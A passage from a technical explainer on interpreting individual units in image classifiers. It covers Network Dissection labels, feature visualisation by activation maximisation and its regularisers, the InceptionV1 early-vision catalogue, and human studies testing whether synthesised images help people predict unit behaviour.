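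Suppose the images have a million pixels in total. The unit then marks 5,000 of them. If 20,000 pixels carry the label "dog" and the unit marks 1,500 of these, the union is 5,000 + 20,000 - 1,500 = 23,500 and the IoU is 1,500 / 23,500 = 0.064. The unit counts as a dog detector, although 70% of the pixels it marks are not labelled "dog".

The fixed threshold keeps IoU scores low, so the cutoff is stricter than it looks. Even if all 5,000 marked pixels lay on dogs, the IoU would be only 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25. A rare label with 200 pixels in the whole dataset could score at most 200 / 5,000 = 0.04, so no unit could count as its detector. Bau, Zhou and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

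To test the labels, they used AlexNet trained on photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Raters first identified the units that people could describe. Other raters then saw fifteen images per unit, with the active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of those regions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, adds that the raters did not know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase. The last row of this table is the product of the first two and shows roughly what share of all units in a layer have an automatic label that people accept.

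| Layer of AlexNet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units that people could describe | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Automatic labels accepted for these units | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Human labels accepted for these units | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Units with an accepted automatic label | 22% | 28% | 35% | 40% | 54% |

The figure for layer 1 is low mostly because Broden's vocabulary of colours and textures fits only a minority of AlexNet's first-layer filters well. Of the 57 first-layer units that people could describe, 55 fell under colour or texture. In layer 5, 114 of 194 fell under objects. Some disagreements between the raters and the method came from word choice. For example, raters described one layer 4 unit as a window detector, while the method labelled it "chequered".

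Bau, Zhou and colleagues also used the method to test whether single units are special. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 units in layer 5, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the number of different labels that matched a unit fell by 80%. This supports Olah's argument for starting with units, and it seems to conflict with the BERT result, where random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that the top patches for some rotated directions, such as one for heads, looked highly consistent, while the IoU over the whole dataset was lower than for the best single unit. The BERT annotators looked at ten top examples, which would not reveal a lower score over the whole dataset.

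Networks trained to add colour to grey photographs provide another check. They never receive colour as input, and Network Dissection found almost no colour detectors in them.

The method keeps only the best label for each unit, so it hides polysemantic units. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, one unit in mixed4e responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, but it would get only one label based on the score alone.

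Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the hand-marked regions with regions from a segmentation network, which labels every pixel automatically. This extended the list to 1,825 concepts, but the segmentation network has an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects, and its mistakes affect every unit's score. The researchers applied the method to VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

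A unit with a low IoU can still be a fairly good detector. Unit 150 in the last layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the training labels was "airplane", although several were places that often contain airplanes, such as runways and hangars. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used the unit by itself to pick out images from ImageNet's two airplane classes. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4, which gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

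### Naming units without a fixed list

Newer systems can name a unit without any marked regions. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. CLIP scores every photograph against every word on a long list, and the unit gets the word whose scores across the photographs most closely track its activations. The CLIP-Dissect paper checks names in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for a known class, but hidden units have no known answer to check against.

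MAIA, a system from 2024, uses a model that handles both text and images to run experiments on a unit. The model looks at dataset examples, suggests what they have in common, then generates or edits images to test the suggestion and measures the unit's response. MAIA's developers tried it on artificial units whose behaviour they had defined, so they knew the right description. Success on these units may not carry over to real ones, which can respond to things nobody would think to build into an artificial unit.

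*LINE* (2026) describes a system that uses a large language model to refine names for units over several rounds. It named one randomly selected unit "hen", where CLIP-Dissect and a similar system gave labels such as "chicken", and another "aquatic biome", where they gave "snorkeling" or "coelenterate". The researchers judged their own names more accurate. In a more demanding test, they used an image generator to remove only the named object from a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activations of two units in a ResNet almost to zero.

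The removal test shows that the named object was necessary for the unit to activate on that photograph. A unit that responds to both volcanoes and bonfires would also pass the test for volcanoes, because removing the volcano from a photograph would still stop the unit from activating.

Oikarinen and Weng's test can expose such omissions. They describe a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts and use that description to predict its activations on new images. With the invented description 3 × "bus" + 1 × "yellow", the predicted activation is 4 for a yellow bus, 3 for a red one and 1 for a lemon. If the unit also responds to bonfires, its activations on images with bonfires will be higher than predicted. However, a description can predict well by naming something that merely accompanies the real cause. A label that passes both tests is much safer than one that passes only one of them.

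### Changing one property at a time

Properties occur together in photographs. Lemons, for example, are both yellow and round, so photographs of lemons cannot show whether a unit responds to the colour or the shape. Controlled stimuli can separate the two because they are images made to differ in only one property. Plotting the unit's response against that property gives a tuning curve.

The 3×3 edge filter has a simple tuning curve for orientation. If an image brightens smoothly by 0.1 per pixel in a direction θ, measured from the horizontal, each row is brighter in the right column than in the left by 0.2 cos θ, and the three rows add up to 0.6 cos θ. The response is 0.6 when the image brightens to the right, 0.3 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Between 90 and 270 degrees the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0.

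For units that respond to curves, Gorton used drawn curves of many orientations and radii. The plots give each response in standard deviations of the unit's activation, which shows how unusual the response is and lets readers compare units with different scales. Since orientation is an angle, one can also draw the tuning curve around a circle, with distance from the centre representing the response.

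Colour needs a different change. Engilberge and colleagues ran thousands of photographs through VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16, once in colour and once in grey. They averaged each unit's activation over all positions and images and defined

colour sensitivity = mean activation in colour - mean activation in grey.

A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 in colour and 0.4 in grey has a sensitivity of 0.5. Negative values mean that the unit responds more to grey images. The subtraction comes after averaging, so if colour raises a unit's activation by 1 on every red object and lowers it by 1 on an equal number of green ones, the unit scores 0 even though it depends heavily on colour. Averaging the absolute change for each image would avoid this.

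They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if the absolute value of its score was more than twice the standard deviation of the scores in its layer. About 7.1% of units in each layer were colour-sensitive, with small variations. We can learn little about the network from this steady share, because the rule would find some colour-sensitive units in almost any layer. In a bell-shaped distribution around zero, about 5% of values lie beyond two standard deviations, however wide the distribution is. The scores themselves are more informative, and on average they fell with depth.

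Engilberge and colleagues next measured which colours the selected units preferred. They used 100 images, each filled with one fully saturated hue, and plotted each unit's response against hue around the colour circle. Most of these tuning curves had one or two peaks. One unit responded to nearly every hue except one.

When shown plain coloured images, a unit in the last convolutional layer had a single peak in its response, at yellow. The photographs that activated it most were all of yellow buses, so the shape seems to matter as well. Other colour-sensitive units did not respond to any of the plain images, presumably because they need a shape or texture along with the colour.

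## Synthesising images that activate a unit

Activation maximisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a chosen unit's response. The researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand what the unit detects, as they do when testing it with drawn curves or plain colours. Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent introduced the idea in 2009, and researchers now usually call the resulting image a feature visualisation.

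The main argument for the method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. In two of its examples, the photographs that most activate unit 6 of mixed4a don't show whether it responds to baseballs or to stripes, and those for unit 492 don't show whether it responds to buildings or to the sky. Photographs of buildings usually include some sky, but a synthesised image has sky only if adding it raised the activation or if the method used to keep the image tidy put it there.

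### Gradient ascent on the image

Training changes a network's weights to suit the images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x, looking for

x* = argmax [a(x) - λR(x)],

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its weight. Each step moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the bracket:

x ← x + η (∂a/∂x - λ ∂R/∂x),

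with a step size η. The 3×3 edge filter from the first section is simple enough to do by hand. Its activation changes by -1, 0 or 1 per unit of brightness in the left, middle and right columns, so these weights are the gradient. A step of η = 0.1 from uniform grey darkens the left column by 0.1, brightens the right one by 0.1 and raises the activation by 0.6. The next step does the same. With no penalty, the values grow for ever.

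Let R be the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from grey, and λ be 0.5. The ascent then stops where each pixel equals the corresponding filter weight, so the synthesised image is a picture of the filter. This agrees with the earlier result that the input that best activates a first-layer filter is the filter itself.

For a unit in a deeper layer, the gradient changes as the image changes, and there may be many images where no small change would increase the unit's activation. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different results.

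### Why the plain version produces noise

If the only constraint is a limit on pixel values, the image for a deep unit fills with fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that tuning the step size did not help. After enough steps, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

They do not fully understand the noise, but they think that layers which skip positions cause much of it. Suppose a filter 3 pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves along a row of pixels with a stride of 2. It covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6. Pixels 2 and 4 are each covered twice, while pixels 1, 3 and 5 are covered once. The gradient of the total output therefore alternates between 1 and 2, and every step adds a striped pattern that was in neither the filter nor the image. In the first layer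 of InceptionV1, which has 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, a pixel contributes to 9, 12 or 16 positions depending on its location. Pooling layers add patterns of their own.

Another cause is that many very small changes add up. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high contains 150,528 numbers. If an output changes by 0.01 per unit of brightness in each of them, shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output increases it by about 15, and nobody would see the difference. That direction varies from pixel to pixel, so the shift looks like noise. Adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly to make a classifier fail, rely on the same sensitivity. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the same gradient ascent procedure to visualise units and to make adversarial examples. They point out that natural images consist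 mostly of coarse patterns, so the noise is very different from anything in the network's training data.

### Regularisers and what they assume

A regulariser is anything that steers the search away from adversarial noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place the options on a spectrum from no regularisation, which produces this noise, to a search through real photographs, which brings back the problem of telling whether a unit detects buildings or the sky that appears with them.

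Penalties on pixel values keep the image from growing without limit, but they do little about fine patterns. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty on total variation, the differences between neighbouring pixels, in 2015. One version, for a single row, is

R(x) = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ - xᵢ)².

The penalty is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A smooth ramp from 0 to 1 over ten pixel steps has a penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. A sudden edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1, and stripes that alternate between 0 and 1 for ten steps have a penalty of 10. This suppresses noise, but it also penalises a real edge more than a ramp. Blurring the image after every optimisation step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbours of similar brightness, preserves strong edges. All these methods assume that the unit responds most to smooth images, which is a poor assumption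 for a unit that detects mesh or fine stripes.

Random transformations discourage some patterns without explicitly penalising them. Before each step, the procedure slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so the search favours images that have a high average activation across these changes. Moving one-pixel-wide stripes by one pixel swaps their bright and dark lines, so even and odd shifts push the pixel values in opposite directions and their effects cancel. A broad shape hardly changes when it moves by one pixel. The method assumes that the unit tolerates small changes in position, angle and size. Even small shifts proved very effective.

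A different approach changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. By a Fourier transform, any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency f, a strength and a position. In photographs, the strength of the waves falls roughly in proportion to 1/f. One can therefore write the wave of frequency f in the image as z/f, so that z has about the same typical size at every frequency, and do gradient ascent on z. If g is the gradient for that wave in the image, then

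change in z = η g/f, so change in the image = η g/f².

For the same gradient, a wave ten times as fine grows a hundredth as fast. With the optimiser Adam, which evens out step sizes between coordinates, the slowdown is closer to tenfold. Every image remains possible, but fine noise takes much longer to build up.

Colours need similar treatment, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition to find independent coordinates. If there were only red and green, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the first new coordinate would change red by 1 and green by 0.9, and the second would change green alone by 0.44. An optimisation step in these coordinates changes brightness faster than it changes the contrast between red and green.

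Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, found that optimising pixels on InceptionV1 gave images that looked like noise, while optimising Fourier coordinates gave usable ones. The reason is less clear. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert note that changing coordinates does not change which images are best, so it might only speed up the search. Consistent with this, their images were still improving after very long runs. But with all other regularisers switched off, Fourier coordinates still seemed to reduce the noise, which suggests they may also affect which image the search reaches.

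### Learned priors and MACO

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a second network to keep the synthesised images natural. They trained a generator G to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture, then looked for the z that maximises the unit's activation, a(G(z)). The search can only return pictures that G can produce. In another version, they changed the image using both the unit's gradient, to increase the activation, and a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, to make the image more probable.

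Methods that use a generator trained on photographs produce the most photographic images, but this realism makes the images harder to interpret, as it does with dataset examples. If the generator draws a dog's head with a collar, the collar may be there because the unit responds to it or because dogs often wear collars in the training photographs.

Fel and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2023, magnitude-constrained optimisation, or MACO. In a Fourier transform, each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which says where its bright and dark lines fall. MACO fixes every r at the value typical of natural images and optimises only the phases:

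x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), with r fixed,

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fine waves can't become stronger than they are in photographs, however steep the gradient. The total of the squared pixel values also stays constant, so the image can't grow without limit.

MACO's constraint on frequency magnitudes does not guarantee a natural image, although Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, write that MACO keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. Natural magnitudes with random phases give something like a picture of clouds, and the constraint also allows other unnatural arrangements. It can also exclude the image that activates a unit most. A unit that prefers regular stripes responds best to an image with nearly all its strength at one frequency, but MACO has to spread the strength over all frequencies.

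### Positions, channels and directions

The formula works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the image. For a single unit, one can maximise either its activation at one position or its average activation over the whole map. If one position is used, usually the central one, the gradient is zero outside that position's receptive field, so the rest of the image does not change.

Maximising the whole map fills the image with copies of the pattern. The appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which contains an image for every unit from mixed3a to mixed5b, describes the early ones as tilings for this reason. A tiling shows several versions of the pattern at once, but it can make a shape look like a texture. If it matters whether a unit responds to one circle or many, maximising a single position is better.

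To synthesise an image for a class, *Feature Visualization* and Zhu and Cangelosi both maximise the class's score instead of its probability, because the softmax function, which turns the final scores into probabilities, depends on the differences between scores. If "bee" has a score of 2 and the only alternative has 1, "bee" has a probability of 73%. Raising its score to 4 gives 95%, but so does lowering the other score to -1, which doesn't require anything that looks like a bee.

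For a direction, one could maximise the weighted sum of its units' activations. Suppose the direction gives two units equal weights. Activations of 10 and 0 then beat activations of 4 and 4, because their sum is 10 against 8, although only the second pair points along the direction. Dey and colleagues avoided this by maximising the cosine similarity between the direction v and the activation vector a,

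(a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖),

averaged over all positions. It is 0.71 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The price is that cosine similarity ignores strength, so a faint image can score as well as a strong one.

The researchers used synthesised images to study how a whole layer varies. They collected activation vectors from a million photographs, using one random position in each, and looked for a few directions that account for the variation. They synthesised images for evenly spaced points along each direction. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the images along one direction changed from broad vertical stripes to fine ones, and along another the dark and light sides of an edge swapped. The best method, independent component analysis, recovered all three properties built into an artificial set of Gabor filters, while principal component analysis missed the angle. On the real layers, the researchers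 compared the images with properties they already expected to find, and warn that this invites confirmation bias.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a unit for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. In their experience, random directions often look interpretable too, but less often than single units do. This fits both the high rate of interpretable random directions in BERT and the advantage of single units in Network Dissection.

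### Several images for one unit

One run of the search produces one image, but a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune clustered the photographs that activate a unit and started one run from each cluster. For the "bell pepper" output, this produced separate images of peppers in different colours and settings.

*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler way, which is to optimise several images together and reward them for being different. One first computes a Gram matrix G for each image, with an entry for every pair of units i and j in a layer:

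Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p), summed over positions p.

An entry of the Gram matrix G is large if its two units are active at the same places. Each entry is a sum over all positions, so G describes the textures in an image but not where they are. The diversity term is minus the total cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of all pairs of images. The search maximises this term along with the activations.

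For unit 143 of mixed4a, a single run produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. But the diverse images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, and they all showed fur. The dataset examples also pointed to fur, and included a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. For unit 55 of mixed4e, the images showed cats, foxes and cars, so the unit is polysemantic.

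*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) used the approach to sort units in VGG-19. One unit in a middle layer responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. The grid's angle and the position of its lines varied freely between images, but the spacing stayed the same. Another unit needed a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The paper calls the first a texture detector and the second a shape detector, and treats them as the ends of a scale, with most units in between.

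Properties that stay constant across diverse images are also informative. High-low frequency detectors, a family of units in mixed3a, respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that this contrast remained in every diverse image, which is moderate evidence that the units detect nothing else. The search starts from noise and follows gradients, so it could miss a second kind of input that activates the units but is hard to reach that way.

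Because the term pushes images to differ, it can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, and split a category in unnatural places. For a unit that responds to balls, the images mixed footballs with golf and tennis balls instead of showing each kind separately.

### A working recipe

Most images in *Feature Visualization* use the same settings, which are still a good starting point. Steps 1 and 5 add precautions.

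1. Take the unit's value before the ReLU as the target. If the starting noise leaves the unit inactive, the gradient after the ReLU is zero and the image never changes.
2. Start from random Fourier coefficients, scaled by frequency, with decorrelated colours.
3. Before each step, pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, scale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees either way, shift it again by up to 8 and crop off the padding.
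4. Run the network, compute the gradient with respect to the coefficients and update them with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Repeat for 2,560 steps.
5. Note the final activation, repeat the run with other starting noise and with a diversity term, and compare the results with dataset examples from several levels of activation.

Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 steps throughout, so shorter runs can be enough for a first look.

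Fine speckle or a regular checkerboard means the regularisation is too weak or the search is working on raw pixels. A blurred image with no edges suggests the regularisation is too strong, particularly with a total variation penalty. If the image never changes from its starting noise, the gradient is probably zero and the unit may be dead. Patterns that stay close to the border suggest missing padding.

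Other failures are harder to see. If different units all give similar pictures, the picture probably comes from the prior. An activation far above any that photographs produce is normal to some extent, since the search is free to exaggerate, but it makes the image weak evidence of how the unit behaves on real input. If repeated runs give unrelated images, no single image should be taken to represent the unit. The next section covers whether seeing such images helps people understand a unit.

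### A copy of InceptionV1 that behaved differently

Researchers can also synthesise images from the wrong version of a network. The team that first catalogued InceptionV1's units used a version written in the TensorFlow software, but later researchers often work in PyTorch. A library called Lucent provides a PyTorch copy of the network and the tools to synthesise images from it. Gorton wanted to study the same network as the earlier work, so compared the two versions. The copy had the right weights, but slight differences in its local response normalisation, the step described earlier for AlexNet, significantly changed the model's behaviour. Gorton corrected them and submitted the fix to the library.

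Gorton does not specify what the differences were, but one could arise in the normalisation layer. TensorFlow's standard layer multiplies a constant by the sum of the squared activations, while PyTorch's multiplies it by their average. With AlexNet's constants, five neighbouring units with activations of 100 each come out at about 23 if the layer uses the sum, but at about 44 if someone copies the same constants into a layer that uses the average. Pictures of the weights would not show this difference, because the weights are the same in both cases.

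Such an error is hard to notice from synthesised images, because the altered network still has edge and curve detectors, and the images synthesised for them look plausible. Dey and colleagues also used Lucent, four years before Gorton, so their results for the second layer may describe the altered network. The first layer would not be affected, because it comes before any normalisation. Running the same photographs through both versions of the network and comparing the activations layer by layer reveals the fault in minutes.

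### Methods from 2025

Recent work has mostly extended the method to other architectures, particularly vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them, so its units have no small receptive fields. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the Fourier procedure with random transformations to three convolutional networks and one transformer, ViT-B/16. For the "ladybug" output, the images from all four networks showed red and black spots. Images from MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat the whole insect, and the transformer's images were more diffuse.

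In the middle layers of MobileNet, the synthesised images show stripes and edges first, then honeycombs and grids, then fur and eyes. The paper attributes the transformer's diffuse images to the way its patches exchange information. That may be right, but the same number of steps was used for all four networks and these images were judged by eye, so the settings may suit convolutional networks better.

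Yamauchi and colleagues measured the quality of the images synthesised by TEXTER, their system for explaining a classifier's decisions in words. For a given photograph, TEXTER finds the six units that contributed most to the predicted class, uses MACO to synthesise an image that maximises their summed activations, and uses CLIP to choose phrases that match the image. A good image should contain what led to the prediction, so the researchers tested whether the classifier recognises the original class in it. They did this for single units and for directions from a sparse autoencoder. DINO, in the table, is a way of training a network without labels.

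| Classifier | Class recognised, single units | Class recognised, autoencoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

Single units worked better than the learned directions for the convolutional networks. For the transformers, single units hardly worked at all and the autoencoder was essential, probably because a transformer's single units mix features more, so the six strongest do not add up to the evidence for a class.

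However, this test scores the image with the same classifier whose units were used to synthesise it. Adversarial noise would pass easily, so a score of 99% shows that the image contains the features the classifier uses, but not that a person would recognise it. Judging by eye has the opposite weakness, because it favours clear images even when the prior supplied most of their content.

### The catalogue of early InceptionV1 units

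The largest use of these images so far is *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which sorts all 1,056 units in the network's first five layers into families. The layers are three ordinary convolutions, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by mixed3a and mixed3b. For each unit, the researchers looked at a synthesised image, dataset examples and the unit's weights to the layers before and after. They then used the image as the unit's name. They compared it to a variable name in a program, since it is easier to remember than a number but isn't meant to describe everything the unit does.

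| Layer | Units | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters (44%), colour contrast (about 41%) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | low-frequency patterns, Gabor filters, complex Gabors, colour contrast, multicolour |
| conv2d2 | 192 | lines (about 25%), colour contrast, textures, tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | curves, high-low frequency, black-and-white, small circles and eyes, triangles |
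| mixed3b | 480 | object boundaries, circles, spirals and other curved shapes, fur, early heads |

Dey and colleagues count 28 Gabor filters in the first layer, about 44% of its units. Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a newsletter article about the catalogue, gives a combined share of 85% for the two main families, Gabor filters and colour-contrast units. Colour-contrast units, which respond to a change from one colour to a nearly opposite one, therefore make up about 41%, and about ten units belong to neither family.

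Even the recognisable units in this layer are less tidy than those in other networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suspect that too little gradient reached the first layer during training, since InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation and Adam. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs, like the edge filter and its mirror image in the first section. Units in conv2d1 combine these pairs into complex Gabors, which respond to an edge whichever side is bright and are less sensitive to its exact position.

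About a quarter of the units in conv2d2, some 48, detect lines. Others in the layer detect small curves and corners, and one detects very small circles. Units that respond to the absence of colour first appear in mixed3a. Boundary detectors in mixed3b respond to a change in colour or texture, mostly regardless of which side has which. Other units in that layer respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, probably because ImageNet has so many breeds of dog.

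Network Dissection's automatic labels would have missed much of this. In mixed3b, the method assigns object labels to many units that look like curve or boundary detectors, though such an early layer could hardly recognise those objects. It labels unit 372 "cat", but the unit's image and examples suggest whiskers that point to the left, which the fixed list of labels doesn't include.

The catalogue's labels rest on the judgement of its writers, who spent much longer on some units than on others. Some families became the subject of whole articles, while many units got a few minutes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues call many of the families categories of convenience and leave open whether a different grouping would be as good. Exact percentages for families are therefore less informative than they seem.

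The team estimated in 2020 that it understood about 80% of early vision, which would leave some 200 of the 1,056 units unexplained. It claimed to understand about 3,000 of the whole network's 10,000 units well. Of the early layers, the team found mixed3b the most frustrating. Many of its units seem to be partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

Some of the unexplained units probably had no single meaning. The catalogue left unit 44 of conv2d1 uncategorised, for example, and Gorton's sparse autoencoder split it into several directions, which respond to brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. It also split a labelled unit, number 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. One of the resulting directions detects boundaries in general, and the other detects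 fur boundaries at the same angle.

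## Checking whether the images describe the unit correctly

An image can activate a unit strongly and still give people a wrong idea of what the unit does. Researchers have tested for this by measuring how well people who see the images predict the unit's response to new photographs, and how well they predict the effect of changing part of a photograph. They have also compared how a network processes synthesised and natural images. Images that pass one of these tests may fail another. For example, a person can match photographs by their general look without knowing which part the unit responds to.

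### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on hidden units, using InceptionV1. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. They had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's activations, activates it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

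Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs. Without any references they were close to the 50% that guessing gives. If people knew the answer in a share k of the trials and guessed in the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 - k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy - 1.

This gives 64% for the synthesised images and 84% for the photographs. People were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

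In a second experiment, with 23 people, accuracy was 72% and 91%. It fell to 64% and 73% when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units that looked especially clear in published images than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Photographs have an advantage here because the two images to choose between are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues considered this fair, since people usually want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. They also made the task as easy as possible by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes, so they regarded the accuracies they measured as upper limits.

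Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by choosing photographs with less extreme activations, at a level that about one photograph in a hundred exceeds. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthesised ones. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the harder photographs belonged to a separate group. This fits the earlier evidence that the strongest examples are a poor guide to weaker activations, and it suggests that the 82% figure greatly overstates how well people understand a typical unit from synthesised images.

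### Comparing small, large, old and new networks

The harder task was part of a comparison of nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so there is less need to store several features in each one.

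Zimmermann and colleagues tested about 84 random units per network, with around 30 people per unit, and found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People's accuracy with photographs was about 80% for every network. Photographs helped more than synthesised images even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although that training improved the synthesised images. The method for synthesising images was developed mostly on InceptionV1, which may have put the other networks at a disadvantage. To reduce this, they adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term for each network. The results for photographs don't depend on the synthesis method.

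Testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a photograph q to a set of reference images E. For each photograph, they computed

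Δ(q) = s(q, strong references) - s(q, weak references),

and converted the difference between the two photographs into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α[Δ(strong photograph) - Δ(weak photograph)]),

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to human results. Suppose the strong photograph has similarities of 0.5 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the weak one has 0.3 and 0.4. The differences are 0.2 and -0.1. If α were 6, p would be σ(1.8), or 86%. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

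The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across units, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in the human data. It also predicted which untested units 236 new participants would find easy or hard. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (rank correlation of about -0.6).

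Such a score combines how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is with whether the examples contain several themes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures the two separately and checks both measures against human judgements.

### A shortcut in the two-choice task

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that people can score above chance on the two-choice task without knowing what a unit detects. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which give almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Participants could presumably rule out the photograph that resembled the weak references.

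This changes the ranking of the two networks. In the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is more than 26 points above its own. The Machine Interpretability Score also uses weak references, so the same shortcut may affect it. However, the shortcut can't fully explain Borowski and colleagues' result, because photographs also beat synthesised images when participants saw no weak references.

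Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without the shortcut and tried them on directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs and maps of where the direction was active in each photograph. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected it to be active, or described it in words. If p is the share of the new photograph's pixels with a lower estimated effect on the direction than the clicked one, and m is the same share for a pixel of average effect, a click above average scores

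0.5 + 0.5 × (p - m)/(1 - m).

With m = 0.7 and p = 0.85, the score is 0.75. A click on a pixel of average effect always scores 0.5, whether the direction is active in one small spot or over half the image.

The best network, trained on labelled photographs, had a typical score of 0.86. DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels, had 0.71, and its participants agreed least in their descriptions. Yet they were the most confident that they had understood the directions. Confidence is therefore poor evidence of understanding, which weakens studies that rely on ratings. For example, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether features were interpretable.

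Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between these scores and ImageNet accuracy, and concluded that the two are largely independent. Their estimated correlations were between -0.48 and -0.60, about as strong as the one across 835 networks. But they tested only six networks, which is too few to establish a correlation of that size, so their results don't contradict the larger study.

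### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

People can match photographs correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit detects buildings and someone thinks it detects the sky above them, they will still choose the right photograph most of the time. Covering part of the image can separate the two explanations, because hiding the sky should have little effect on a unit that detects buildings.

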